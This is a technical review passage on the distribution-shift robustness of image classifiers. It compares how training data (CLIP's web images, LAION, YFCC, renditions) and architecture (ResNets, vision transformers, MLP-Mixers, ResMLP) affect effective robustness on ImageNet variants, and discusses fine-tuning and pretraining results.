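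Comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks show how easily conclusions about an architecture's robustness change. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) used one training setup for both and attributed the transformers' advantage on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and stylised images to their attention-like architecture. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* then described convolutional networks that are similarly robust without attention. One of them has a mean corruption error of 41.7, against 42.8 for the transformer DeiT-S, and is 4.1 points more accurate on ImageNet-R, though its clean accuracy is half a point lower. One family's advantage may therefore come from a component that the other can adopt, such as larger patches.

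More recently, *CLIMP* (2026) replaced the transformer image encoder in CLIP-style training with Mamba, which processes patches as a sequence without attention. The best Mamba model averaged 35.2% on five shifted test sets, 2.0 points more than the best transformer, although the transformer did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The paper argues that an architecture's inductive bias can outweigh the amount of training data, but its evidence here is average raw accuracy, not effective robustness.

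*Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) tests a stronger prior instead of a weaker one by comparing ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a version whose features change predictably when the image rotates by 90 degrees. The added structure improved accuracy by 15.3 points under a shift from one collection of dog photographs to another, and by 2.3 points on tumour images from different hospitals. These are also differences in raw accuracy on shifted data. Neither 2026 study includes an all-MLP network.

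## Experiments that change the training data

The comparisons so far change the network or the way it learns, while the training images stay the same or nearly so. Other experiments keep the network and change the images, and they produce much larger differences in effective robustness. These experiments are the main evidence that data, rather than architecture, moves models off the line. Most of them use CLIP, whose gains on natural shifts are larger and more consistent than those Taori and colleagues found with extra data.

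### How CLIP works and how robust it is

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, presented CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn an image or a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training brings the vector of each image close to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. With u for image vectors, v for caption vectors and b for the position of a pair in the training batch, the image half of the loss is

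$$L_{\text{image}} = -\sum_{b}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u_b, v_b)/\tau)}{\sum_{b'}\exp(\cos(u_b, v_{b'})/\tau)} .$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a learned number that sets how strongly small differences count. The other half of the loss swaps the roles of images and captions. This type of loss is called contrastive because it pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart.

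CLIP can classify ImageNet images without training on ImageNet's labels, which is called zero-shot classification. For each of the 1,000 classes, its text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a lion" into a vector, and the model picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's vector.

Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101 of the same clean accuracy, about 76%. The ResNet made five times as many mistakes, averaged over seven natural shifts, as on ImageNet's validation images. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between clean and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues cautioned that they could not tell which feature of CLIP was responsible, because CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its data, its use of language and its lack of training on ImageNet.

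*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP has higher effective robustness than standard models on natural shifts but generally shows no improvement on the rest of the benchmark. CLIP's results are therefore of little help in understanding the released Mixers' lead on ImageNet-C, but they are relevant to the Mixers' deficits on renditions and sketches.

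### Separating language from images

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language in classification, and the contrastive loss. Fang and colleagues did not test architecture, relying on Radford and colleagues' finding that it made no difference among CLIP models.

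To isolate the effect of language, they needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The text contains the class name for 94% of the images. They then trained the same ResNet-50 encoder both with captions and CLIP's loss and as an ordinary classifier with class labels. They trained on random subsets of the data to get classifiers at several levels of clean accuracy.

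| Training on ImageNet-Captions | Clean (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| captions, with OpenAI's text encoder | 38.3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| labels, 60% of images | 41.2 | 33.0 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |

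The network trained on captions has a clean accuracy about halfway between those of the first two classifiers. Its accuracy is slightly below their midpoint on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and about 2 points above it on ObjectNet. Captions thus gave no general advantage over labels when the images were the same.

Half a million captions may be too few to teach a text encoder much, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million captions, and kept its weights fixed. Clean accuracy rose to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve. All these networks are far less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit of language that appears only at a larger scale.

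Fang and colleagues ruled out two more causes with shorter tests. More than a hundred variations in the wording of the class descriptions changed effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Networks trained on ImageNet's images with other contrastive losses, such as that of SimCLR, which uses no text and matches two altered versions of the same image, showed little or no effective robustness. Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, did somewhat better than these contrastive methods but much worse than CLIP, and the researchers could not explain why. On the number of images, they mainly cited the earlier finding that training on a random part of a dataset moves a model along the line but not off it.

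To test the remaining explanation, the training distribution, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP gains effective robustness. They trained a ViT-B/16 on the images alone with SimCLR, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. They used the text only to find those names. The model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was also similar, although it was trained without a language model.

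The YFCC experiment used a ViT-B/16 and the ImageNet-Captions experiment used a ResNet-50, so the architecture changed along with the data. The accuracies published by Crabbé and colleagues avoid this problem because they include ResNet-50s trained on several datasets. The last column of the table was calculated for this report from their rounded accuracies and their baseline, a line with a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. The average covers ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

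| Training data for ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, class labels | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| ImageNet-Captions | 28 | 10 | 0 |
| YFCC-15M | 32 | 18 | +7 |
| CC-12M | 36 | 27 | +14 |
| OpenAI's 400 million images | 60 | 44 | +21 |

CC-12M, a set of captioned images from web pages, has fewer images than YFCC-15M, but training on it gives twice the effective robustness. With the architecture fixed, changing the source of the images shifted effective robustness by up to 21 points. By comparison, Chen and colleagues' Mixer-B/16 was within 1.4 points of the ResNet line on all three shifted test sets when trained with SAM.

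### Robustness from different web sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found that training on a varied collection of images does not make a network robust to every shift. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder separately on six sources: YFCC, LAION (images from web pages), CC-12M, RedCaps (Reddit), Shutterstock and WIT (Wikipedia). Each source supplied between 5 and 15 million images.

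The best source depended on the test set. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, CC-12M and Shutterstock were well ahead of the other three sources on ImageNet-R. All six sources produced the same line on ImageNetV2, which is consistent with that test set having no unusual style or viewpoint that one source could cover better than another.

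Nguyen and colleagues then trained a model on a mixture of 7.5 million YFCC images and 7.5 million LAION images. It followed a line between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Using all 30 million images raised accuracy but did not move the line. As the share of LAION grew, the line moved smoothly from YFCC's position to LAION's. Adding a second source therefore made models less robust than training on the better source alone, even though the mixture was more varied.

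Averaging the outputs of two models had the same effect as mixing their training data. When Nguyen and colleagues gave equal weight to the predictions of a YFCC model and a LAION model, the combination fell on the line of a single model trained on an equal mixture. The same was true when they combined models from all six sources. Researchers can therefore estimate the line for a new mixture without training on it.

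These experiments support the claim that data determines effective robustness, but a data source seems to help only with particular shifts, perhaps those whose images resemble its own. The models were fairly small and inaccurate compared with CLIP. They all used ResNet-50, so the experiments don't show whether another architecture would respond to the same sources in the same way.

### A baseline with two clean accuracies

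The main objection is that ImageNet accuracy is an unfair baseline for comparing a model trained on ImageNet with one trained on web images, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. ImageNet's validation images come from the same source as its training images, so a network trained on ImageNet benefits from details of how the dataset was made, while a web-trained network does not. The web-trained network's ImageNet accuracy is therefore low relative to its general ability, so the line predicts a low accuracy under distribution shift, which the network easily exceeds.

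Shi and colleagues showed the problem by plotting ImageNetV2 accuracy against accuracy on two different reference test sets. With ImageNet as the reference, models trained on YFCC were mostly above those trained on ImageNet. With held-out YFCC images as the reference, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models. Each group looked more robust when the reference images came from the same source as the other group's training data.

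Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference accuracies at once. If x is accuracy on ImageNet and y is accuracy on held-out images from the web collection, the baseline is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + c .$$

On logit axes this is a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is a model's vertical distance from it. YFCC and LAION have no class labels, so Shi and colleagues built test sets by searching the text for ImageNet class names and keeping 50 images for each class with enough matches. The YFCC test set has 451 classes and the LAION test set has 408. To fit the plane, they trained ResNets and CLIP models on each collection, on random parts of it, and on mixtures of ImageNet and web images.

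They fitted each baseline to all the models together, not to the ImageNet models alone. The table therefore gives the difference in average effective robustness between the web-trained models and the ImageNet models, calculated from their results.

| Test set | LAION lead, line | LAION lead, plane | YFCC lead, line | YFCC lead, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +2.6 | −0.1 | +2.9 | 0.0 |
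| ImageNet-R | +18.9 | −0.1 | +6.2 | +1.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +16.3 | −0.4 | +3.2 | +0.8 |
| ObjectNet | +6.1 | +0.6 | +4.3 | +0.5 |

The web-trained models' lead almost disappears when measured against the plane, which also fits much better than the line. For the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.22 to 0.98. A second predictor always improves the fit to the models it was fitted to, but the plane also worked well for most models that Shi and colleagues had left out. A ViT-B/32 trained on the full LAION-400M was 38.9 points above the line on ImageNet-Sketch but 1.3 points below the plane. On ImageNet-R, it was still 7.5 points above the plane.

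Using their definition, Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models do not have better effective robustness than standard classifiers. The choice of training data still matters, because a LAION-trained network classifies far more sketches correctly than an ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy. The plane predicts this advantage from the network's accuracy on other LAION images. Those images probably include drawings, in which case accuracy on them already measures some of the ability that ImageNet-Sketch tests. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the shifted test sets may be more familiar to models trained on web data.

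They recommend keeping the ordinary single-reference measure for networks trained on the same images, so Mixers trained from scratch on ImageNet can be compared with the usual line. A Mixer pretrained on another collection would need a second reference test set drawn from that collection, and outside researchers can't build one for JFT-300M because it is private to Google.

### Drawings and near-copies in web data

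Web collections might contain the test images or very similar ones. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of sketches with a duplicate in the training data but only 35% of those without a close counterpart.

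To test whether near-copies of test images explain CLIP's robustness, the team took each test image and removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than its closest match in ImageNet's training set. They measured similarity by comparing vectors from a CLIP image encoder. CLIP models retrained on the remaining data lost only a little accuracy on the corresponding test sets, so near-copies are not the main explanation.

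Removing the closest matches still leaves many other drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole category. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether fine texture was preserved or simplified. They used 13,000 of these to train classifiers that sorted 200 million images. Strict thresholds gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Depending on the threshold, renditions make up 8% to 14% of LAION but only 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training set. Even without near-copies, the 2023 study's collection was at least 6.4% renditions.

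The team trained CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 encoder on training sets of equal size, with and without renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because some rendition test sets contained natural photographs. The table gives average accuracies on five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets after cleaning.

| Training set of 57 million images | Natural test sets (%) | Rendition test sets (%) |
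|---|---|---|
| natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| natural images, 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The strict filter also removed tens of millions of ambiguous images, so the first and last rows differ in more than renditions. But replacing 13 million natural images with renditions restored the lost accuracy. On most rendition test sets, the model trained on natural images had about 40% of the other model's accuracy at every training-set size from 4 to 57 million, so scale alone did not close the gap.

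Natural images helped a little with renditions, since models that started with more natural images needed fewer added drawings to reach a given accuracy. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP does well on renditions mostly because its training data included them. This also explains why Nguyen and colleagues found that the best source of training data depends on the test set.

Drawings in the training data can't explain the gain on ordinary photographs. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, models trained only on natural LAION images had the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION, and both were above the ImageNet line. Shi and colleagues' objection applies more directly here, because measuring against their plane removed almost all of the web-trained models' lead on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

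By these estimates, ImageNet's training set contains roughly 5,000 to 15,000 renditions, and the training data of every network trained on it from scratch includes the same ones. If all the networks in the comparison were trained only on ImageNet, differences in exposure to drawings cannot explain the weak results of Rahman and Lee's Mixer on sketches and renditions.

### Different architectures trained on the same data

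Architecture may also affect effective robustness, even though training data has a large effect. OpenAI's CLIP models can be used to test this because OpenAI trained several image encoders on the same data. The table gives the accuracies that Crabbé and colleagues report, averaged over the same five shifts as before, with effective robustness calculated in the same way.

| OpenAI image encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
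|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60 | 44 | +21 |
| ResNet-101 | 62 | 49 | +24 |
| ViT-B/32 | 63 | 50 | +25 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68 | 60 | +31 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75 | 72 | +38 |

The CLIP transformers appear more robust than the CLIP ResNets, but they also have higher clean accuracy. When shifted accuracy is plotted against clean accuracy, CLIP models follow a steeper line than ImageNet models, so a more accurate CLIP model has higher effective robustness whatever its architecture. ResNet-101 and ViT-B/32 are the closest in clean accuracy, and the transformer is ahead by one point on both clean and shifted images. A line on logit axes through only ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 predicts the shifted accuracies of the other three models to within 1.5 points, about as precisely as the rounded figures allow. These results show no sign that a transformer is more robust than a ResNet of equal clean accuracy.

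The networks that Crabbé and colleagues trained on ImageNet with class labels show the same pattern at a lower level. Two ResNets and two vision transformers, with clean accuracies from 70% to 80%, are all between 0 and 1.7 points above the baseline. These figures are averages over five test sets, so they could hide differences that cancel out. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet-Captions had slightly lower clean accuracy than a ResNet-50 trained on 60% of it (40.5% against 41.2%), but was 2.4 points more accurate on ImageNet-R.

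Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) tested the same OpenAI models in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* and reached a different conclusion. They report that the vision transformers substantially outperformed the ResNets in both clean accuracy and robustness. They used altered images from six applications, including driving, satellite imaging and food photography. A language model chose alterations to suit each application, such as clouds for satellite images.

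They measure robustness by mean corruption error relative to a ViT-L/14, where lower is better. Like the original mCE, this measure does not adjust for clean accuracy. The next table lists every pair of a ResNet and a transformer whose clean accuracies on an application differ by at most one point.

| Application | ResNet | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption error | Transformer | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption error |
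|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food photographs | ResNet-101 | 72 | 1.48 | ViT-B/32 | 71 | 1.51 |
| Satellite images | ResNet-101 | 75 | 1.49 | ViT-B/32 | 75 | 1.40 |
| Industrial objects | ResNet-50 | 65 | 1.05 | ViT-B/16 | 65 | 0.98 |
| Industrial objects | ResNet-101 | 77 | 0.83 | ViT-L/14, QuickGELU | 78 | 0.74 |
| Facial expressions | ResNet-50 | 68 | 1.28 | ViT-L/14, larger images | 68 | 0.97 |

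With clean accuracy matched, the base-size transformers are 6% to 7% better on two applications and 2% worse on the third. The only large advantage is on facial expressions, where the transformer is much bigger and also receives higher-resolution images. On driving and medical images, no pair of networks is close enough in clean accuracy to compare. Controlling for clean accuracy thus removes most of the transformers' lead, but a small lead may remain. Clean accuracy is also less closely related to accuracy on corrupted images than to accuracy on ImageNetV2, so differences of this size between two networks are not surprising.

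Convolutional encoders do better on other tests. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) examined 84 zero-shot CLIP models with ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and EVA encoders (EVA is another transformer). Models with convolutional encoders were more stable on tests of three-dimensional understanding and better at finding the same point of an object in two pictures, especially when the viewpoint changed a lot. The training data varied across these models, so the comparison is less controlled than one among OpenAI's CLIP models.

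Tu and colleagues found that the source of a CLIP model's training data determined which trend the model followed under changes in factors such as colour, pose and object size. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images shared one trend, and models trained on OpenAI's data followed another. Neither source was better on every factor.

Training also changes what a given architecture learns. Tu and colleagues report that CLIP models, including those with convolutional encoders, rely more on shape than other models do. One CLIP ViT-B/32 had a shape bias of 57.5% as a zero-shot classifier and 40.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, but 56.1% when fine-tuned on ImageNet with a contrastive loss instead. The training objective can therefore affect shape bias even when the images are the same, which limits how far the claim that data determines a model's behavior extends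 beyond accuracy.

Crabbé and colleagues found a similar pattern inside the networks. In most of the robust zero-shot CLIP models, including both ResNets and vision transformers, a few features in the final layer had far larger values than the rest. Networks of the same designs trained on ImageNet or ImageNet-Captions had no such features. In this respect, a ResNet trained on web data is more like a transformer trained on web data than like a ResNet trained on ImageNet.

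None of these experiments varied the training data of a Mixer. Fang and colleagues used ResNets and a ViT-B/16, Nguyen and colleagues trained their CLIP models with ResNet-50, and Shi and colleagues used ResNets and vision transformers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP with ViT-B/32 in both of their studies, and OpenAI's encoders are all ResNets or vision transformers. Tu and colleagues included Mixers, but only among 127 comparison models without language training, which they grouped by training method, not architecture.

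The vision transformers are still relevant because, like a Mixer, they split the image into patches and use no convolution after that. Their prior is weaker than a ResNet's, yet they are about as robust on natural shifts when clean accuracy and training data are equal. Unlike them, a Mixer uses fixed weights for each location, which may be why Chen and colleagues' Mixers were slightly lower relative to the ImageNetV2 line than the matching transformers.

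## Mixers pretrained on larger data sets

For all-MLP networks, there is good evidence that pretraining raises clean accuracy, but much less about what it does to shifted accuracy.

### Clean accuracy by pretraining set

Tolstikhin and colleagues pretrained Mixers on each of three data sets and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The table shows their clean accuracy (in %) with 224-pixel images, alongside that of vision transformers of the same size.

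| Network | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | 76.44 | 80.64 | 80.00 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.67 | 84.59 | – |
| Mixer-L/16 | 71.76 | 82.89 | 84.82 |
| ViT-L/16 | 76.11 | 84.46 | 85.63 |
| Mixer-H/14 | – | – | 86.32 |
| ViT-H/14 | – | – | 86.65 |

Mixer-L/16 gains 13 points from the first column to the last, and its gap to ViT-L/16 shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.6 and then 0.8. The gap between Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16 instead grows from 3.2 to 4.0 points with ImageNet-21k, so extra data narrows the gap only if the Mixer is large enough. The training recipe also changes between columns. Training on the two smaller data sets used strong augmentation, while training on JFT-300M used only crops and flips and ran for 7 epochs with Mixer-B/16 and 14 with the other networks.

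To isolate the effect of the number of images, Tolstikhin and colleagues also pretrained networks on 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of JFT-300M for the same number of steps, then fitted a linear classifier to five ImageNet images per class. On the smallest subset, the Mixers overfitted more than the ResNets. As the subsets grew, Mixer-L/16 kept improving after the ResNet had levelled off, and it narrowed the gap with ViT-L/16. One would expect this of a weak prior, which lowers accuracy when data are scarce and matters less when they are plentiful.

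None of this shows whether pretraining changes effective robustness, because a more accurate network should also do better on shifted images. Andreassen and colleagues fitted a baseline for ImageNetV2 that makes the expected gain explicit:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{ImageNetV2}) = 0.9225\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{clean}) - 0.4896 .$$

For Mixer-L/16, the line predicts 59.2% accuracy on ImageNetV2 after training on ImageNet alone and 75.0% after pretraining on JFT-300M. Pretraining could therefore raise the model's ImageNetV2 accuracy by almost 16 points and still leave it with an effective robustness of zero.

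### Pretrained Mixers on shifted images

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested Mixers on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. They used Mixer-B/16, L/16 and H/14 pretrained on JFT-300M, plus an H/14 pretrained on a version of JFT with 2.5 billion images, all fine-tuned on ImageNet. They compared these with vision transformers and Big Transfer (BiT) ResNets, also pretrained on large labelled collections. On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, they restricted each network's predictions to the 200 classes in that dataset.

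Minderer and colleagues conclude that the best recent models, including Mixers, are more robust to distribution shift than older ones. However, this conclusion does not adjust for clean accuracy, and the recent models are far more accurate on clean images. They also found that model families compared in largely the same way on the natural shifts as on ImageNet. This is roughly what would happen if all families fell on the same line relating clean to shifted accuracy, but the comparison is too coarse to reveal a departure of a few points from that line. They plot accuracy under shift and have released the underlying measurements, from which others could calculate effective robustness.

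Their main subject was calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be correct. To measure the disagreement, they sorted the n answers by confidence into 100 equally large groups B₁ to B₁₀₀ and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_i) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_i)\big| .$$

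As corruptions became more severe, calibration worsened more slowly for Mixers and vision transformers than for the other families. Extra data did not seem to be the reason. After a standard correction for general over- or underconfidence, a BiT ResNet-50 had a calibration error of 0.0185 with ImageNet pretraining, 0.0182 with ImageNet-21k and 0.0185 with JFT-300M. At every scale of pretraining, the BiT networks had a worse combination of accuracy and calibration than Mixers and vision transformers.

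Minderer and colleagues suspect that the spatial prior of convolution is responsible. If so, Mixers and ResNets could differ in the confidence of their wrong predictions even when their error rates are equal. The evidence is indirect, because they systematically varied the amount of pretraining data only for ResNets, and the model families also differ in optimizer and training schedule.

### ResMLP with and without ImageNet-21k

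In *ResMLP*, Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron (2021) directly compared three ways of training ResMLP-B24/8, a large version of a close relative of Mixer that combines patches with a single fully connected layer. They tested each trained network on ImageNetV2. One learned from ImageNet's labels alone, another also learned to imitate a convolutional network's predictions (distillation), and the third started from 60 epochs of pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

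The last two columns of the table are a new calculation from their accuracies and Andreassen and colleagues' line.

| Training of ResMLP-B24/8 | Clean (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Predicted (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.0 | 68.6 | 70.0 | −1.4 |
| ImageNet with distillation | 83.6 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 84.4 | 74.2 | 74.4 | −0.2 |

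Pretraining raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 5.6 points. The line predicts 4.4 of these, so pretraining moved the network mostly along the line. The other 1.2 points brought the network from slightly below the line up to it. The BiT ResNets that Taori and colleagues tested after the same kind of pretraining were also on the line or a little below it.

Distillation had the same effect without additional images, so the recovery does not depend on new data. Touvron and colleagues observe that ResMLPs overfit slightly more than similarly trained networks, and that both distillation and more data partly correct this. The smaller ResMLPs fit this explanation. Trained on ImageNet alone, the 12-layer and 24-layer small models are only 0.3 and 0.1 points below the line, and distillation changes their effective robustness by at most 0.2 points. A 1.2-point difference between single training runs is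 also little more than ordinary scatter on ImageNetV2.

In the same paper, Touvron and colleagues tested the effect of architecture by replacing the layer that combines patches in the 12-layer ResMLP while keeping the training recipe the same. This comparison helps show how large these numbers are. Effective robustness is again calculated from Andreassen and colleagues' line.

| How patches exchange information | Clean (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
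|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | 56.5 | 43.1 | −0.7 |
| one fully connected layer (standard ResMLP) | 76.6 | 64.4 | −0.3 |
| MLP, as in a Mixer | 77.3 | 65.7 | +0.2 |
| 3 × 3 convolution | 77.3 | 65.7 | +0.2 |
| 3 × 3 convolution, separate for each channel | 76.3 | 64.6 | +0.3 |
| 3 × 3 depth-separable convolution | 77.0 | 65.5 | +0.4 |

The MLP and the full convolution have identical accuracies on both test sets, although only the convolution builds in locality. The network that cannot combine patches loses 20 points of clean accuracy as a result, but it still stays within a point of the line. So on ImageNetV2, neither the method of mixing patches nor pretraining on ImageNet-21k moves an all-MLP network far from the line.

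ImageNetV2 is the test set on which data should matter least, since CLIP models trained on six different web sources all followed the same line there. Renditions and sketches would be more informative. The timm library has suitable ResMLP weights, which Hugging Face's *Model card for resmlp_big_24_224.fb_in1k* and Hugging Face's *Model card for resmlp_big_24_224.fb_in22k_ft_in1k* describe. Both cards list 129.1 million parameters, which identifies the networks as the 8-pixel version in the table above and not the 16-pixel version, which has 115.7 million. ("in22k" is another name for ImageNet-21k.)

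Timm also has a Mixer-B/16 that Alibaba's MIIL group pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. It is the natural model to compare with Google's Mixer-B/16, which timm wrongly labels as having the same pretraining. Without the MIIL model's accuracies on shifted test sets, though, it is unknown whether pretraining moved this Mixer along the line or off it. According to Hugging Face's *Results*, timm's result files cover all models with pretrained weights on clean and shifted test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. These files could therefore extend the ResMLP comparison and allow one for Mixers without new training. The two Mixer-B/16s would still differ in training recipe as well as data.

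### How fine-tuning removes effective robustness

The pretrained ResMLP's position on the line may be due more to fine-tuning than to pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues followed BiT ResNets pretrained on JFT-300M through every epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet. Midway through, the networks were well above the ImageNetV2 line, and larger ones reached higher peaks. Networks trained from random weights never rose significantly above the line. By the end of fine-tuning, the pretrained networks had no effective robustness left on ImageNetV2.

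The largest of these ResNets kept some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet through the end of fine-tuning. A fully fine-tuned Mixer might likewise have some on ImageNet-R even if it has none on ImageNetV2, so the ResMLP result does not rule out a lasting benefit of pretraining.

The source and variety of the pretraining images affected the size of the peak. In related experiments with CIFAR-10 and its replacement test set, the peak grew with the share of JFT-300M used for pretraining, then levelled off. It was also higher for networks pretrained on larger and more varied collections. Training on ImageNet between ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about a point.

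At their peak, the pretrained networks also made different mistakes from ordinary ones. Andreassen and colleagues collected the 4.8% of ImageNet validation images that every standard model got wrong, and the best network at its peak classified 237 of them (10%) correctly. They found no visible pattern in those 237 images. Pretraining can thus lead a ResNet to an unusual solution without changing its prior, and further training on ImageNet makes its answers more like those of other networks again.

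Several ways to keep the benefit have been tested. Continuing to train on the old images alongside the new ones kept a ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy at 63% instead of 39% when it moved from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, but did not preserve its effective robustness. Reusing the original class outputs did not help either, and training on harder examples raised effective robustness but lowered final accuracy. Forgetting the earlier task therefore does not seem enough to explain the loss.

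Andreassen and colleagues found that models lost effective robustness during fine-tuning across different architectures, learning rates and loss functions, and even when only the last layer was trained. They did not fine-tune a Mixer, which could lose its effective robustness faster or more slowly than a ResNet. Mixers probably lose it too, so fine-tuned checkpoints would be a poor place to look for the effect of pretraining data.

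### Testing pretrained networks without fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues used a BiT ResNet pretrained on JFT-300M to classify ImageNet images without fine-tuning, by matching JFT-300M's classes to ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower than the best zero-shot CLIP model's, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was the same. The ResNet learned from labels, without the captions or contrastive loss used to train CLIP, so neither is necessary for this level of effective robustness.

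In *LiT*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe a method that doesn't require matching classes. They keep the weights of a pretrained image network fixed and train a text encoder to match its vectors to those of the image network, using a contrastive loss on captioned images. The two networks can then classify images from written class names, as CLIP does. They report that the method works with ResNets, vision transformers and Mixers.

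The published results on shifted images include those for a ViT-L/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with a text encoder trained on public captions. The model happens to match a standard ResNet-50 in clean accuracy.

| Network | Clean (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 75.8 | 63.8 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 26.5 |
| ViT-L/16 with text encoder | 75.7 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 37.8 | 54.5 |

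Relative to Andreassen and colleagues' ImageNetV2 line, the ResNet-50 is at +0.1 points and the transformer at +3.0. The fine-tuned ResMLP, also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, was at −0.2. The two pretrained networks differ in architecture, so fine-tuning may not explain the gap between them. A comparison within one network, the larger transformer ViT-g/14, is more informative. It scored 70.5% on ObjectNet after fine-tuning on ImageNet and 82.5% with its weights fixed and a text encoder added.

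Shi and colleagues' objection to using ImageNet accuracy as the only baseline also applies to these results. It matters less when two architectures are trained on the same data, since any bias from this baseline should affect both about equally.

The most useful experiment for Mixers would therefore be to train a Mixer and a vision transformer on the same web images and test both without fine-tuning. In a CLIP-style version, the image encoder would be either a Mixer-B/16 or a ViT-B/16, with the same captions, text encoder and number of training steps. Training each on several random subsets of the data would give a line for each architecture instead of a single point. With enough images, both could be trained without the strong augmentation that complicates comparisons of Mixers trained on ImageNet. If training data determines effective robustness, the two lines should nearly coincide on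 every natural shift, as those of OpenAI's ResNets and transformers do. If the Mixer's line were consistently lower on sketches and renditions, its weaker prior would be a plausible cause, because both networks would have seen the same drawings.

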